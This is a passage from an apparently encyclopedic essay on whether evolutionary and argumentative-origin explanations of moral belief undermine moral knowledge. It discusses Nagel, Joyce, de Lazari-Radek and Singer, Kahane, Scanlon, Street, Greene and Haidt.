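The argument from persuasion may also prove too much. Mercier and Sperber think that all reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, including the reasoning they used to reach that view. If this function makes conclusions unjustified, we aren't justified in believing the argument's first premise.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a general form of this reply in *The Last Word* (1997). He argues that nobody can step outside reason and judge it as a whole, because any argument that reason is unreliable itself relies on reason. We believe the theory of evolution because of evidence and arguments, so it can't give us grounds for doubting evidence and arguments in general. Nagel thinks something similar is true in ethics. If Ana learns that her views about credit come from her upbringing or her genes, she still has to decide what to do about Tom. To decide whether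 to discount those views, she has to consider more reasons.

The sceptic can avoid contradicting herself by doubting only moral reasoning, since the evidence about evolution doesn't depend on any moral claim. Nagel's point about Ana shows that Ana can't avoid moral reasoning, but not that she can rely on it, just as a lost hiker has to choose a path even if she can't rely on her choice. But if people use the same ability for moral and scientific reasoning, this sceptic has to explain why moral reasoning is less trustworthy.

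### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematicians prove theorems about prime numbers with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and nobody doubts the proofs for that reason. So the third premise is false as it stands. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* applies the comparison to ethics. If there are good moral reasons, and people sometimes believe things because they recognise those reasons, then explaining their beliefs only by biological and social causes would be as misleading as explaining a competent mathematician's beliefs without mentioning that she understands the proofs.

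That reply is conditional, and Joyce thinks morality and mathematics differ on the condition. Suppose three lions are chasing you, two give up, and you slow down because you think none are left. Mistakes like that would have put our ancestors in danger, so we can explain why simple arithmetic helped them only by assuming that it is true. But we can explain why believing in duties to their children helped them without assuming that they had such duties. Mathematicians therefore built on abilities that had to be accurate to be useful, and they can also check each other's proofs line by line.

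The comparison shows that we can't reject a moral conclusion just because people reached it with an ability that evolved for persuasion. We also need to know whether anything in moral argument keeps people accurate, as the lions did with counting.

### What would make listeners discerning?

Mercier and Sperber argue that listeners keep persuasion tied to the truth. In the calculation about Ben, he could learn from a biased speaker because people with wrong views found good arguments less often than people with right ones. But this requires Ben to be hard to fool, which itself needs an explanation.

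In practical matters, people can learn from their mistakes. A hunter who accepts a bad argument about where the deer have gone finds no deer. If Ben accepts a bad argument that Tom did nothing wrong, he may never discover his mistake, though he might if they write the next proposal together and Tom takes the credit again. So people could learn to judge arguments about what someone did, why he did it and whether they can rely on him, because misjudging a partner harms them.

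Listeners learn no such lesson from arguments about moral principles. A Virginia planter who accepted Jefferson's case for keeping slaves suffered nothing for it, while the people he enslaved suffered a great deal. If he had rejected it and freed them, he would have lost much of his wealth and perhaps some friends. So the consequences he faced would have taught him to find the bad argument convincing.

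Listeners may still apply skills they learned in practical disputes to moral arguments, such as noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow or that a speaker exempts himself from his own rule. The experiments on logic problems support this to some extent, because people recognised good arguments about cards and imaginary couples, where a mistake had little effect on them. But people are worse at judging logic when they care about the conclusion, as they did with arguments about abortion.

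The second premise therefore looks weakest for moral arguments that depend on facts or consistency, and stronger for arguments about basic principles. The campaign against the slave trade used both kinds. Witnesses could confirm what Clarkson wrote about the ships, and Wilberforce could show that the planters contradicted themselves. But neither testimony nor exposing contradictions could show that an African's suffering matters as much as an Englishman's, so people who didn't already accept that had to come to accept it in some other way.

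### A principle that evolution would not favour

One possible route is to grasp the principle directly by reason. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) defend this view in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a reply to Street that draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought it rational for people to pursue their own good, and also rational to treat any one individual's good as no more important than any other's, but he despaired of reconciling the two.

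De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, which undermines the principle of self-interest. But it doesn't explain why anybody believes the impartial principle, since a person who cared as much for strangers as for her own children would tend to leave fewer descendants. They conclude that the evolutionary argument doesn't undermine the impartial principle and that we should side with it.

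Kahane doubts that evolution explains belief in egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good, because complete egoists would have done badly in the small groups our ancestors lived in. But his main objection is that the impartial principle doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits our belief that pain is bad, and we would be left with equal concern for everyone's good but no idea what is good for them. If we can keep the belief about pain despite its origin, we may be able to keep partiality too.

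A defender of the impartial principle can answer that people believe pain is bad because they have felt it and can tell it is worth avoiding. That is plausible, but a mother can say just as sincerely that she can tell her own child has a special claim on her. In a later article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) reconsiders the argument and finds the case for utilitarian reasons more stable than the case for egoism, but argues for a more sceptical approach.

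Belief in impartiality may be easier to explain by persuasion than by the benefits of looking after one's family. If people have to offer reasons that others can share, as Blancke says, then "everyone's interests count equally" is a good candidate for such a reason. So if people evolved to reason with others, we should expect them to come up with this principle, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend against Street's argument, and a sceptic would take that as a reason to distrust it.

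### If agreement is part of moral truth

A constructivist can accept the same explanation and draw the opposite conclusion. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that correct moral principles are those that people can justify to one another. If he is right, people who evolved to look for reasons that others will accept are well equipped to find moral truth.

In another reply published with Greene's essay, Mark Timmons uses Scanlon's view to answer the charge of coincidence. If moral truth consists of the principles people would reach by reflecting properly on their first judgments, we should expect the principles to resemble the judgments. Street answers her own dilemma in a similar way. On the kind of view she describes, what a person has reason to do depends on what that person would judge once all her value judgments were in balance with one another. Evolution supplied many of the judgments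 she starts with, but there is no truth about her reasons, independent of her value judgments, for them to miss.

Greene's answer to Timmons is "garbage in, garbage out". If our indifference to distant children survives reflection, the supposed moral truth depends on the accident that our ancestors never met people from far away. If it doesn't, reflection may lead to utilitarianism, which Greene would welcome. But to call the indifference garbage, Greene has to make the moral judgment that distance doesn't matter. The best support for that judgment comes from arguments like Singer's variations on the pond, which anybody can test and dispute, so Greene has to trust some moral reasoning to make his case.

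Constructivists have more trouble with the difference between actual and proper agreement. Tom might win over the whole department by charm. The guild members agreed that a master could take an apprentice's credit, but no apprentice had a say. Constructivists would reply that a principle is correct only if everyone it affects could accept it while reasoning well and knowing the facts, which is a much harder test than persuading the people in the room. A person who evolved to persuade her neighbours needs only reasons they share, so on a constructivist view she may get close to moral truth only if people unlike her can object.

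### Truths for creatures like us

Haidt thinks there can be moral truths that hold for creatures like us but not for every rational being. Greene cites him and Björklund for an "anthropocentric" approach, which gives up on deriving morality from first principles and accepts that it is contingently human. Sweetness is a rough comparison. It is true that sugar is sweet, and a person with a bad cold can be wrong about whether her tea is sweet. But sugar is sweet only because of how human tongues respond to it, and a creature with a different tongue wouldn't be missing anything about sugar. Similarly, how human beings live together and what they care about might make it true that Tom wronged Mira.

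This view avoids much of the sceptical argument. If human intuitions help to make moral claims true, we can't dismiss a claim just because an intuition lies behind it. But Haidt has to say which intuitions count. The people he and Wheatley hypnotised felt that Dan, the student council representative, had done wrong, though he hadn't. If whatever a community feels is true for that community, the guild members were right about apprentices, and arguments could spread the community's shared feelings but not correct them.

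More plausibly, moral truth depends on what people would feel if they knew the facts, had heard from everyone involved and were free of influences such as hypnosis. People would need reasoning to establish the facts, and to point out that two cases are alike or that a reaction came from an irrelevant word. Haidt's model allows for this through arguments between people and, more rarely, through private reflection. Greene would still object that even well-informed people may have feelings that come from an accident of evolution.

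Moral judgment also differs from tasting sweetness because it can respond to reasons. Ben may stop blaming Tom when he learns that Mira asked to be left out, but a good argument doesn't change how sugar tastes to anyone. If there are moral truths for creatures like us, they depend partly on how we respond to reasons, so Haidt can't explain them by intuition alone unless he counts some intuitions as responses to reasons.
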